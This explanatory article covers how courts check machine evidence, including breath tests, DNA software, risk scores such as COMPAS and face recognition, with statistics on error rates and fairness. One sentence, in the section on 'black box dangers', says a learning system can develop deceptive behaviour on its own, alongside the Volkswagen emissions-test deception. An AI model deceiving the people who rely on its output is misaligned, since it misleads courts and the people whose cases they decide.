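# Human review of algorithmic evidence in courts

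## What algorithmic evidence is and who has to check it

Algorithmic evidence is a machine's output that someone offers in a legal case to prove a fact or inform a ruling. Examples include the slip from a breath tester, a balance from a company's accounting software, the statistic by which DNA software links a suspect to a stain, and the score that a judge reads before deciding on bail. Human review is the work a person does to find out whether such an output is accurate before a court relies on it. The parties do much of the checking, since the side that a result hurts has the best reason to look for faults in it. A neutral arbiter then decides whether to rely on the output. The arbiter is the judge, juror, arbitrator or tribunal member who decides the dispute and has no stake in who wins.

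Courts have handled machine evidence for well over a century. *Machine Testimony* (2017), an article by Andrea Roth that has shaped much of the later American debate, traces this history from nineteenth-century clocks, thermometers and barometers, whose readings judges presumed correct, to the Drunk-O-Meter of 1938, the tabulating machines of the 1960s and today's proprietary programs. Roth thinks the shift from human to machine proof has, on the whole, made fact-finding more accurate. It has also hidden more of the work behind each result. A police officer using the Drunk-O-Meter had to calculate the blood-alcohol figure from a colour test and a weight, while its modern successors do the calculation and print the figure.

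### Kinds of output

Machine outputs differ in what they assert, and so in how they can be wrong.

| Kind | Example | What it asserts | One way it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Breath-alcohol reading | A driver had this much alcohol in the blood | The instrument picks up alcohol left in the mouth |
| Record | Balance in an accounting system | This sum came in, or is missing | A clerk mistyped an entry, or the software added wrongly |
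| Inference | DNA likelihood ratio, face match | The trace or image points to this person, to a stated degree | The program's assumptions do not suit a poor sample |
| Prediction | Risk score | This person is likely to miss court or be arrested again | The pattern in past cases does not hold for people like this one |
| Generated or enhanced content | Machine-written transcript, sharpened video still | These words were spoken, or the scene looked like this | The software fills a gap with plausible words or detail |

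Errors in some kinds of algorithmic evidence are much easier to catch than in others. A laboratory can check a breath-alcohol reading against a blood sample from the same night, and an accountant can trace an account balance back to receipts. A prediction about what a defendant will do if released can be checked only after the ruling, and if the judge keeps the defendant in jail, it may never be checked. An inference about a DNA mixture is harder still to check, because nobody can look up the correct statistic for a real crime-scene sample.

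Roth recounts a murder case in Potsdam, New York, in which two programs gave different results from the same DNA data. In 2011 someone strangled a twelve-year-old boy, and police came to suspect Nick Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother. Analysts could not tell whether Hillary had contributed to a DNA mixture from under the boy's fingernail. Police sent the data to Mark Perlin, the creator of a program called TrueAllele, and in 2014 he reported no statistical support for a match. A year later a new district attorney had the data run through a rival program, STRmix, which calculated that the mixture was 300,000 times more probable if Hillary had contributed to it than if a random person had. Both programs do probabilistic genotyping, which computes how strongly a DNA mixture supports one account of who contributed to it over another. Such programs use different assumptions, so two of them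 can disagree even if neither contains a coding mistake. Their disagreement seems much closer to a difference of opinion between experts than to a difference between instrument readings.

Some machine-produced exhibits need no check on the machine's accuracy. An email stating that John ran the red light is its author's claim, and the mail software only transmits it. A device that copies a tiny amount of DNA so that a laboratory can test it is a tool and makes no claim either. Roth's test depends on what the proponent, the party offering the evidence, wants to use it for. Even the most opaque program raises no question of accuracy if its printout is offered only to show that the printer had ink. The distinction is sometimes unclear. A voicemail recording only carries the caller's words, but an automatic transcript of it depends on software that can transcribe a heavy accent incorrectly.

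### Proof, advice and the two people who check

Most of these outputs reach a court as proof. The prosecution offers a breath reading, for example, because the driver's alcohol level is part of the offence. Judges usually use risk scores as advice when setting bail or passing sentence. This difference matters greatly in the United States, because the Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply to bail and sentencing hearings. A score can therefore influence a prison term without passing the tests a breath reading faces at trial, although constitutional guarantees such as due process still apply.

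At a jury trial, the judge and the jury both check the evidence. Before the jury hears it, the judge, as gatekeeper, decides whether it is reliable enough to admit. The jury, as fact-finder, then decides how much weight to give the admitted evidence, and may give it none. A judge who sits alone does both jobs. They are then harder to keep separate, because a judge who excludes a result has already seen it.

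A judge can admit algorithmic evidence without deciding that the machine was right. The committee notes printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Rules of Evidence* (2023) adopt a standard from a 1994 appeals decision, which requires proponents to show that their experts' opinions are probably reliable, but not that they are correct. A judge can therefore admit testimony from two experts who used competing methods and reached opposite answers, and let the jury choose between them. The opposing party can still challenge the evidence with cross-examination, contrary evidence and argument.

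### Authenticity, reliability and weight

Suppose the prosecution offers a breath-test slip that reads 0.09, just over the limit of 0.08 that most American states use.

Authenticity concerns whether this is the slip that the police station's instrument printed for this driver on that night. The standard is low: Rule 901(a), in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party offering it claims. The officer who ran the test can usually supply that evidence in a few sentences. Detecting fabricated recordings, including deepfakes, is also a question of authenticity.

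Reliability concerns whether the instrument measures alcohol accurately, and whether it did so on this occasion. An infrared breath tester has to distinguish drinking alcohol from substances with a similar profile, such as acetone. Its software converts breath alcohol to blood alcohol using a "partition ratio", which some defence experts say differs appreciably from person to person. If an officer tests a driver too soon after the driver vomits, the instrument may measure alcohol from the mouth instead of the lungs. Any of these faults would make the number on the slip wrong, even if the slip is authentic.

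The last step is to weigh the evidence. If the judge admits the slip, the fact-finder must decide how strongly a reading of 0.09 proves a level above 0.08, given the instrument's margin of error and other testimony, such as that the driver walked steadily or that a barman served the driver eight drinks.

American courts have confused reliability with both of the related concepts, although the distinction is easy to state for a breath-test printout. Much of the law on expert and machine evidence is an attempt to correct that confusion.

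### The American tests

The oldest test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court in Washington refused to hear an expert who relied on an early lie detector. The court held that a novel scientific method must first have gained "general acceptance" in its field. Under *Frye*, a judge has to find out what the relevant scientists think of the method, but does not have to assess the science. A judge without technical training can manage this, though much of the outcome then depends on which scientists count. Roth argues that for software, the relevant community should include software engineers as well as, say, geneticists.

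The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), though some states, New York among them, kept the older test. *Daubert* made the judge responsible for examining the method itself. The Court offered five considerations:

- whether anyone can test the technique, or has tested it;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
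- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards control its use;
- whether it has general acceptance, which survives here as one factor among several.

No single factor is decisive. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to all kinds of experts, including engineers and accountants. It also said that general acceptance within a discipline proves little when the discipline itself is unreliable, and gave astrology as an example.

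Under the current federal Rule 702, a qualified expert may testify if the proponent shows that, more likely than not, (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the fact-finder, (b) the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods, and (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case. Machine outputs often meet (c) without clearly meeting (d), because a program may work well in general but have no established record on the kind of sample in the case or in the laboratory that used it.

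The judge in Hillary's case excluded the STRmix result because of this kind of gap, although he was applying *Frye*. He found that the developers had properly validated STRmix and that it was generally accepted, but the state laboratory that produced the raw data had not run the internal validation studies that New York's forensic science commission required. Hillary was acquitted in September 2016. Such exclusions are rare. When Roth wrote, courts had almost always admitted the results of DNA-mixture programs despite objections.

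Rule 702 was amended in 2023 partly because many judges were leaving it to the jury to decide whether an expert had too little data or had misapplied a method. They treated these objections as a matter of weight. The committee responsible for the federal evidence rules wrote in its note that such rulings applied the rule incorrectly. According to its reporter, Daniel Capra, in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), the committee took six years to produce the amendment. The Supreme Court had settled the burden of proof in 1987, but the committee added it to the text of the rule because courts kept overlooking it. The committee also wrote in the note that a judge deciding whether to admit forensic testimony should, where possible, have an estimate of the method's error rate.

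The wording of Rule 901(b)(9) causes confusion in the other direction, between reliability and authenticity. It lets a party authenticate an item with evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". Its drafters had X-rays and the business computers of the 1960s in mind. The provision is an example of how to authenticate something, not a requirement that machines be accurate. A proponent who would rather not prove accuracy can choose another route, such as a witness who recognises the item. A proponent who does use the provision may not need a witness in court. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that the later Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate results.

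The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried wants the rule-makers to repeal 901(b)(9) and deal with the accuracy of machines under the reliability rules alone. Capra agreed that the provision is misplaced but advised against repeal for now, because simple devices such as electric scales may depend on it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the online edition of the *Texas Law Review*, checked that worry against the case law. Its search found nineteen federal opinions on the provision between January 2020 and April 2026. None concerned a scale or similar device, most involved phones, computers or tracking data, and in only two had the proponent relied on the provision. This is weaker support for repeal than it first appears, because judges seldom write opinions about exhibits that nobody contests, such as a bathroom scale. The essay is more convincing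 about the confusion over the provision. In one of its cases, a federal court in Mississippi held that movement data from a UPS truck was not self-authenticating because the accompanying certificates did not address the system's accuracy.

Rule 702 governs what expert witnesses may say, but it is not clear that it covers a machine result presented without an expert. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a face-recognition match introduced through a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. If a human examiner had compared the two faces and offered an opinion, a judge would have screened it under Rule 702. A proposed Rule 707, still in draft, would close this gap for machine results.

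### Why a machine is like a witness, and why hearsay law does not fit it

Hearsay law might also seem suited to checking algorithmic evidence. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can put the speaker under oath, watch them testify and cross-examine them. A machine's printout looks similar because it is an assertion offered for its truth, and its source is not on the witness stand.

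Border officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado in a remote area in 2003, and prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States illegally. He maintained that he had still been in Mexico. An officer had entered coordinates from a GPS device into Google Earth, and the program had placed a labelled tack on the map, north of the border. Lizarraga-Tirado argued to a federal appeals court that the tack was hearsay. In 2015 the court accepted that a tack placed by hand would have been "classic hearsay", but ruled that the program's tack was not, because no person had made the assertion. It held that concerns about accuracy should be handled under the rules on authentication, or through judicial notice, by which a judge declares a fact to be beyond reasonable dispute.

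Roth agrees that the tack was not hearsay, but she objects that the court then treated it like a physical object. Jurors can look at a bloodstained knife and draw their own conclusions, but they cannot judge a tack on a map that way because its value depends entirely on whether the system that placed it is credible. Lawyers traditionally list four ways a human speaker can mislead: insincerity, ambiguity, faulty memory and faulty perception. Roth describes three counterparts for machines, which she calls "black box dangers".

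A machine's output can be false by design. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions figures during pollution tests, and a system that learns from experience can develop deceptive behavior without anyone programming it. Output can also be sound in itself but mislead its reader, a problem Roth calls inarticulateness. A thermometer in front of an air duct gives a correct reading of the wrong thing, and a diagnostic program that labels a cause of death "most likely" leaves the jury to guess how likely that is. Finally, output can contain analytical errors, which come from coding mistakes, bad assumptions or bad inputs. In Queensland, a coding error in a DNA program altered the statistics in several criminal cases, though generally by no more than a factor of ten. In New Jersey, an expert review of the source code of a breath tester, the Alcotest 7110, found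 it generally reliable but with shortcomings, and the state's supreme court ordered changes to guard against misleadingly high readings.

Some defendants have argued that a machine only repeats its programmer, so the programmer is the real speaker and should testify. This view helps them because it would exclude the output whenever the programmer does not testify. Roth rejects it, as most courts have. In a case about a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates the substances in a blood sample, a federal appeals court observed that the technicians could not have confirmed or denied from their own knowledge that the blood contained drugs. They could only read the data. Programmers are in a similar position, and with machine learning they often cannot predict what their program will produce. Roth compares the programmer to a professor who trained an expert witness. The professor influenced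 the witness's opinion, and a court may occasionally need to hear from someone in that position, but the opinion is still the witness's own.

Roth asks whether the fact-finder will reach more accurate conclusions with information about how a machine produced its output. For that purpose, it does not matter whether the machine thinks. This is her practical answer to another objection, that machines cannot be credible or not credible because they do not think.

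Roth argues against extending the hearsay rule to machines, even if they can mislead as witnesses do. The rule relies on the oath, physical presence and cross-examination, none of which works on a program. It also works by excluding evidence, which is a poor response to machine evidence because courts adopted it largely to avoid relying on fallible human witnesses. The rule has few admirers even when applied to human statements, where it excludes a great deal of relevant evidence and then readmits much of it through exceptions with little empirical basis.

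Cross-examining a human in the machine's place does not solve the problem. In a 1976 contract dispute, an inventor's experts relied on a proprietary computer simulation, and the majority of a federal appeals court thought it enough that the other side could question the experts. The dissenting judge would have required disclosure of the program before trial so the opponent could test it. Roth essentially agrees with him. An expert who reads out a program's result gives it what she calls a "veneer of scrutiny", while the program itself goes largely unexamined. In *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth later extended this criticism to every source whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose, including animals and people who made their statements outside court.

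The law professors Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn share the diagnosis but would drop the comparison with witnesses. According to Vanderbilt University's *How to cross-examine a machine in court* (2019), they argue that a focus on witnesses suited an age when individuals created most of the evidence, and that the law should now look at processes. Their theory seems simpler, since it doesn't have to explain what it would mean for a breath tester to be credible. Roth's version has a legal advantage in criminal cases, because the Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the "witnesses against" them. If a program whose output incriminates the defendant counts as a witness, the defendant has a constitutional claim to some means of challenging it. Judges have objected that confronting a machine is impossible or impractical. Welton (2024) tries to rebut this by working out what confrontation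 would involve for particular kinds of machine.

Roth's proposals mostly concern what the opponent and the jury can learn. Opponents could run the program before trial with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert, and could show the jury where its results have been inconsistent. For some machines, a court might require the people who entered the data to testify, or refuse to convict on the output alone. Roth thinks that what a court demands for each device should depend on how likely a hidden error is, how likely jurors are to overlook it, and what the extra information would cost to produce.

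## What it means for an output to be accurate

How often a tool is wrong depends on which mistakes one counts and which cases one includes in the total. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), by the American news organisation ProPublica, contains three figures that could each be called a tool's accuracy. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that predicts whether police will arrest a defendant again. The reporters compared the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Of those with a medium or high score, 61% had a new arrest. When low scores are included, COMPAS was correct for 65% of people. In pairs where only one defendant reoffended, that defendant had the higher risk rating about 64% of the time. These figures are close, but for many tools they are far apart, and a party can quote whichever looks best.

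### Consistent and correct

PCAST, a council of scientists that advised President Obama, defined the basic terms in a 2016 report on forensic science. A method is repeatable if an examiner gets the same result when analysing samples from the same sources again. It is reproducible if different examiners get the same result from the same samples. It is accurate if examiners get the right result both when two samples share a source and when they do not. It is scientifically valid if its repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy have been measured on many samples like those in real cases and are good enough for the intended use. A method can therefore be valid for one purpose but not for another. For example, a handheld breath tester may be good enough for deciding which drivers to take to the station, but too imprecise to distinguish an alcohol level of 0.079 from 0.081.

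Software can be consistent without being right. A program that uses no random numbers gives the same answer from the same file every time, even when the answer is wrong. In the Hillary case, the prosecution could have rerun STRmix and obtained much the same figure, but that would not have shown whether to believe STRmix's result over TrueAllele's.

The words "reliable" and "error" can mislead a judge. Statisticians often use "reliable" to mean only consistent, whereas PCAST and the courts use it to include accuracy. An expert who calls a program highly reliable may therefore be claiming less than the judge supposes. To lawyers, "error" suggests that somebody did something wrong, but scientists also apply the word to a coincidental match, where everyone followed the procedure and two different people happened to share the features. A laboratory that made no mistakes can therefore still have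 a false positive rate above zero.

### The trouble with "99% accurate"

For a tool that gives yes-or-no answers, the false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it reports as positive, such as sober drivers whom a breath tester reports as over the limit. The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases it misses. Sensitivity, the share it catches, is one minus the false negative rate.

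A judge with a positive result in hand needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are right. It depends on the error rates and also on the base rate, or how common the condition is in the group that takes the test:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

A hypothetical breath tester misses 1% of drivers over the limit and wrongly flags 1% of those under it, so its maker can call it 99% accurate. Police use it on 10,000 drivers at a checkpoint that stops everyone, and on another 10,000 whom they stopped for swerving.

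| | Checkpoint | Stopped for swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers truly over the limit | 100 | 5,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 99 | 4,950 |
| Wrongly flagged | 99 | 50 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 99% |

The device has the same error rates in both columns. At the checkpoint, there are so many sober drivers that the 1% the device wrongly flags equal the number of drunk drivers it catches, so half of the flagged drivers are sober. A device that reported "under the limit" for every driver would also be 99% accurate there.

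Police cameras in London show that a very low false positive rate does not make an alert trustworthy. The cameras scan passers-by and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to a Metro story relayed by the campaign group Big Brother Watch in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is a false alert rate of about 0.0003%. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the same rate for the Metropolitan Police, based on more than three million faces. Yet the force's own *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* credits its cameras with more than 2,100 arrests, so many of its alerts must have been right. The single alert at the stations is not enough to estimate a predictive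 value, and the station figures do not show whether the cameras missed wanted people or none walked past.

Official summaries can leave out how often software matches the wrong person, which is the number that matters most to a suspect. British police search about 19 million custody photographs with software evaluated in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results, the software returned a match in over 99% of searches when the right person was in the collection. This figure measures sensitivity, so software that returned all 19 million photographs in every search would score 100%.

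### A search through a million photographs

A small error rate can produce many false matches in a large face search. In an invented example, police search 1,000,000 photographs for the face in a CCTV still, using software that wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. The search should produce about 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 false matches. If the culprit has a 50% chance of being in the collection, and the software finds him 95% of the time when he is there, the average search also yields 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 right matches. Across many such searches, about 0.475 / 10.475, or 4.5%, of the matches would be right.

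A lawyer who quotes "one in 100,000" therefore has to specify whether that means per comparison or per search. NIST, the American standards institute, calls the rate for pairs of photographs the false match rate (FMR). Its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the collection that return somebody anyway. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* connects the two for a collection of N photographs:

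FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

The result is close to N × FMR when it is small. In the invented search, the result is 99.995%, so the search will almost certainly return someone even if police have never photographed the culprit. The formula assumes that the software treats a search as N separate comparisons. Most programs do, but NIST notes that a significant minority do not, and some keep the false positive rate constant regardless of the collection's size. Only tests of whole searches can measure the error rate of those programs.

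The 4.5% figure treats all the matches in a search alike. A culprit who is in the collection will usually get one of the highest similarity scores, so the top name is more likely to be right than the tenth. But even if the culprit came first every time the software found him, the top name would be right in only 47.5% of searches.

Operators can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, which is the similarity score that a photograph must reach to count as a match. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts false matches to one in 10 million comparisons but finds the culprit only 80% of the time. The average search now yields 0.1 false matches and 0.4 right ones, so 80% of matches are right, but more culprits are missed. British police forces have resisted this trade-off. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully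 argued for using a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. A long list can be useful for finding leads if officers check them, but in some wrongful arrests after face searches they did not. A match from that list is weak evidence in court unless something else supports it. The Home Office classes the results as intelligence, not evidence.

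### Likelihood ratios and the prosecutor's fallacy

Many forensic programs give a likelihood ratio in place of a yes or no:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true / probability of the evidence if the rival hypothesis is true

For a yes-or-no tool, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. For the invented breath tester, this is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, even if it sounds impressive. PCAST gives the example of an expert who testifies that a certain stretch of a gene is exactly 174 units long in two DNA samples. More than 99.9% of people have a stretch of that length, so the likelihood ratio is barely above 1.

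Bayes' rule connects the ratio to what a court wants to know. It is simplest in odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before the evidence is considered, and posterior odds are the odds afterward. Suppose a culprit left a trace in a city and, without other evidence, could be any of about 100,000 residents. The prior odds that a given resident is the source are roughly 1 to 100,000. If a program reports a likelihood ratio of 10,000 for one resident, multiplying the prior odds by that ratio gives posterior odds of 1 to 10, a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. Counting gives the same result. If one person in 10,000 would match by chance, about ten innocent residents match along with the culprit, and nothing so far distinguishes him from them.

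The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence. A prosecutor might tell the jury that an innocent person has only a one in 10,000 chance of matching, so the defendant has only a one in 10,000 chance of being innocent. In this example, the chance that he is not the source is about 91%. Defence lawyers can make the opposite mistake by arguing that the result proves nothing because ten other residents would match too. The result has reduced the field from 100,000 people to about eleven, and ordinary evidence, such as a phone that places the defendant at the scene, could then settle whether he is the source.

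STRmix reported a likelihood ratio of 300,000 against Nick Hillary. The odds that his DNA was in the mixture are this ratio multiplied by the prior odds, which depend on the rest of the case and which the program cannot determine. With prior odds of 1 to 100,000, the odds would be 3 to 1, and with prior odds of 1 to 10, they would be 30,000 to 1. The program also compared hypotheses about whose DNA was under the boy's fingernail, not about who killed him. Hillary had dated the boy's mother and might have left DNA there innocently.

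A court can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Face searches often break this condition because they select people who look like the culprit. If a search selects the wrong man, a witness who then views a line-up may well choose him too. Multiplying the ratio for the search by a ratio for the identification counts the same resemblance twice.

Very large likelihood ratios usually account for coincidence but not for mistakes. PCAST points out that human and technical failures in DNA analysis may be hundreds of times more common than coincidental matches. Suppose the chance of a coincidental match is one in a billion, but sample mix-ups produce a false match in one of every 10,000 cases. The evidence then has a ratio of about 10,000, even if the program correctly reported a billion.

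A program's ratios also need to be calibrated, meaning that they agree with what happens in tests. Ratios near 10,000 should turn up about 10,000 times as often for people who contributed to a test mixture as for people who did not. Larger ratios are harder to check directly because they require more comparisons. A ratio of 300,000 would require at least hundreds of thousands of comparisons with non-contributors.

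### The COMPAS dispute

The choice of accuracy measure for scores that predict behaviour became a public argument about race. COMPAS, the score at issue in *State v. Loomis*, rates defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new arrest and compared black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of new arrests within two years | 51% | 39% |
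| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Likelihood ratio of a score of 5 or more | 1.61 | 2.23 |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that these scores were about equally predictive for both groups, at 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Other researchers defended COMPAS as calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates regardless of race.

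Both sides had described the data correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. She wrote the relation between the measures as

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

where p is a group's base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. Suppose a tool has the same predictive value in both groups, 60%, and the same false negative rate, 35%. At the black base rate of 51%, the formula gives a false positive rate of 45%, and at the white base rate of 39% it gives 28%. To equalise the false positive rates, the developer would have to let the false negative rates or the predictive values differ. Moving the cut-off for everyone does not help as long as the predictive values stay equal, and Chouldechova found that the imbalance in COMPAS persisted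 across the range of cut-offs.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. A medium or high score was weaker evidence about a black defendant than about a white one, with likelihood ratios of 1.61 and 2.23, but the prior odds were higher for black defendants. These differences roughly cancelled out, so the scores were about equally predictive for both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state probabilities, without any cut-off. They considered three conditions:

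- calibration within each group, so that of the people given a probability of 30%, about 30% reoffend, whichever group they belong to;
- the same average score in both groups among people who do not reoffend;
- the same average score in both groups among people who do.

A method can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are equal or it predicts perfectly. To see why, let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do, and suppose both are the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If p differs between the groups, this equation can hold for both groups only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that nearly satisfying the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect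 prediction.

Their calibration condition is stricter than Chouldechova's, which requires only that a given score correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. A tool could pass her test but badly mislead judges by telling them that a score of 7 means a 60% risk when, in both groups, 30% of people with that score reoffend. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so a judge cannot interpret one without knowing how often people with that score have reoffended.

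A score's measured accuracy depends heavily on the data used to check it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters' data set wrongly included some people who had reoffended, which raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, but it did inflate predictive value. With the original error rates and the corrected base rate, the share of people scored medium or high risk who were arrested again falls from 61% to about 52%. The racial gap in false positives remains. The base rates also measure arrests, not crimes. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, part of the difference between the groups comes from policing, and a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups while exaggerating how often black defendants offend.

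A court must choose which inequality to accept, because mathematically it cannot avoid both. If it reads each score the same way for everyone, then among defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, it will wrongly treat a larger share of black defendants than white defendants as risks. If it instead sets a higher cut-off for black defendants so that the false positive rates match, a flagged black defendant will be riskier, on average, than a flagged white one. The court would also be treating people differently by race, which American constitutional law rarely permits. In its reply to the company, ProPublica contrasted the position of judges, the tool's main customers, with that of defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

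Predictive value is the better guide to what a judge should believe about one defendant, because the judge knows the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. It does not settle how much the score should change the outcome. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone labelled high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties is the gap between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the gap in the groups' false positive rates. If the penalties were 18 months and six months, the Broward figures would give black defendants who would not have reoffended about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not have. A court can reduce that difference by limiting how much a score may change a sentence, or by using scores to decide who gets help. Abandoning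 scores does not avoid the problem because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, their theorem applies equally to people who estimate risk, though nobody usually measures a judge's error rates.

### The average and the case at hand

A tool's accuracy in a particular case can differ from its average accuracy. ProPublica found that in Broward County, 61.2% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with high scores. A judge who assumed that "high risk" meant the same for both would overestimate these women's risk of reoffending as a group. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

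The differences can be much larger. In the evaluation of the British police database, the false positive rate at one lower setting was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025). For Black women it was 9.9%, nearly 250 times the rate for white people. According to NIST, the number of false matches for a group also depends partly on how many of its members are in the photograph collection. A vendor's figure from one collection may therefore be wrong for another, even with identical software.

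Philosophers and statisticians call the underlying difficulty the reference-class problem. A 22-year-old woman with no earlier convictions and a high score belongs to the class of people with high scores, the class of women with high scores, and the class of young women with high scores, among others. The share who reoffend may differ in each class, and no statistical rule determines which class is correct. People in narrower classes resemble her more closely, but there are fewer of them, so their reoffending rates are less certain. The narrowest class contains only her, and it has no rate until it is known whether she reoffends.

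There is still a good case for relying on averages. Any judgement about a single case draws on how similar cases turned out. A magistrate who sets a score aside because the defendant seems trustworthy is comparing that defendant with others they half remember, and nobody knows how often such comparisons are wrong. Someone who knows nothing relevant beyond the average will make fewer mistakes over many cases by following it than by guessing. PCAST notes that some forensic methods may allow only one overall estimate of the false positive rate, although the rate for a DNA match can take account of the genotype in the sample and the rate for a fingerprint may depend on the quality of the print. It also holds that an examiner's claim of similarity has no probative value without some estimate of accuracy.

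The main practical objection to relying on average test accuracy is that contested cases are rarely a random sample of the cases tested. The parties often know of something that changes the chance of error, such as a blurred image, a DNA sample from four people instead of two, or a driver who had vomited just before a breath test. If the tests used sharp images and clean samples, the average will overstate the tool's accuracy in the cases where people have most reason to dispute its output.

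Others object in principle that a defendant is entitled to a decision about himself, not about a class. If 95% of a tool's matches are right and a court convicts on every match alone, it knowingly convicts one innocent person for every 19 guilty ones, without looking for evidence that could tell them apart. This objection is more persuasive as an argument for seeking other evidence than for rejecting statistics. The innocent defendant may have an alibi that the guilty ones lack, and courts already convict on the word of eyewitnesses, who also err at some rate.

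The practical objection is harder to answer, but it does not require courts to ignore averages. An average is a reasonable starting point when the case resembles the tests, and a judge can replace it with a figure for a narrower group of cases if someone has measured one. But if the case differs from the tests in a way that is likely to cause errors, and nobody has tested the tool under those conditions, the judge can't use the average to estimate how likely a mistake is. For example, if a breath tester was right for 99% of drivers who waited quietly at the station, a judge can't conclude from that record that it was right about a driver who vomited five minutes before the test.

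## What a judge needs to see about a tool's testing

The party offering a machine's output will usually support it with validation studies, in which testers run the tool on cases with known answers and count its mistakes. A judge has to work out whether the studies cover the result in this case, since even many good studies may not. This doesn't require redoing the statistics.

### Foundational validity and validity as applied

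PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of validity. Foundational validity means that a method can, in principle, be reliable. Showing this requires a consistent procedure that others can reproduce, and measurements of the method's false positive rate and sensitivity from several independent studies. Validity as applied means that someone has used the method reliably in practice, which for a court means in this laboratory and on this sample. Foundational validity corresponds to Rule 702(c), on reliable principles and methods, and PCAST intended validity as applied to match Rule 702(d), on applying them reliably to the facts of the case.

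A method has foundational validity only within the range its tests covered. For example, a DNA program may separate two people's DNA very well but be untested on mixtures of five people's DNA.

PCAST says validity as applied requires evidence that the examiner can use the method correctly and did so in the case at hand. The laboratory should let other scientists review its procedures, results and notes. The examiner should report the error rates from the foundational studies and show that the samples in those studies are relevant to the case. The lack of laboratory validation in Nick Hillary's case was a failure of validity as applied.

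Some failures of application have nothing to do with software. German police once found the same woman's DNA at the scenes of more than 40 crimes, including six murders. According to PCAST, they spent $18 million looking for her before discovering that she worked at the Austrian factory that made their cotton swabs. A perfect DNA program would have reported the same matches, because her DNA was on the swabs.

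### How to read a validation study

Error rates have to come from tests with known answers. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the bureau made one error in every 11 million cases, because it knew of one mistake among 11 million identifications. That figure assumes that the bureau knew of every mistake. When the FBI Laboratory tested examiners on prints of known origin, the error rate was roughly one in several hundred.

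Testers who mix a DNA sample themselves know who contributed to it, but they cannot know the correct likelihood ratio. They can still check whether the program gives high ratios to contributors and low ratios to everyone else, and whether its ratios are calibrated.

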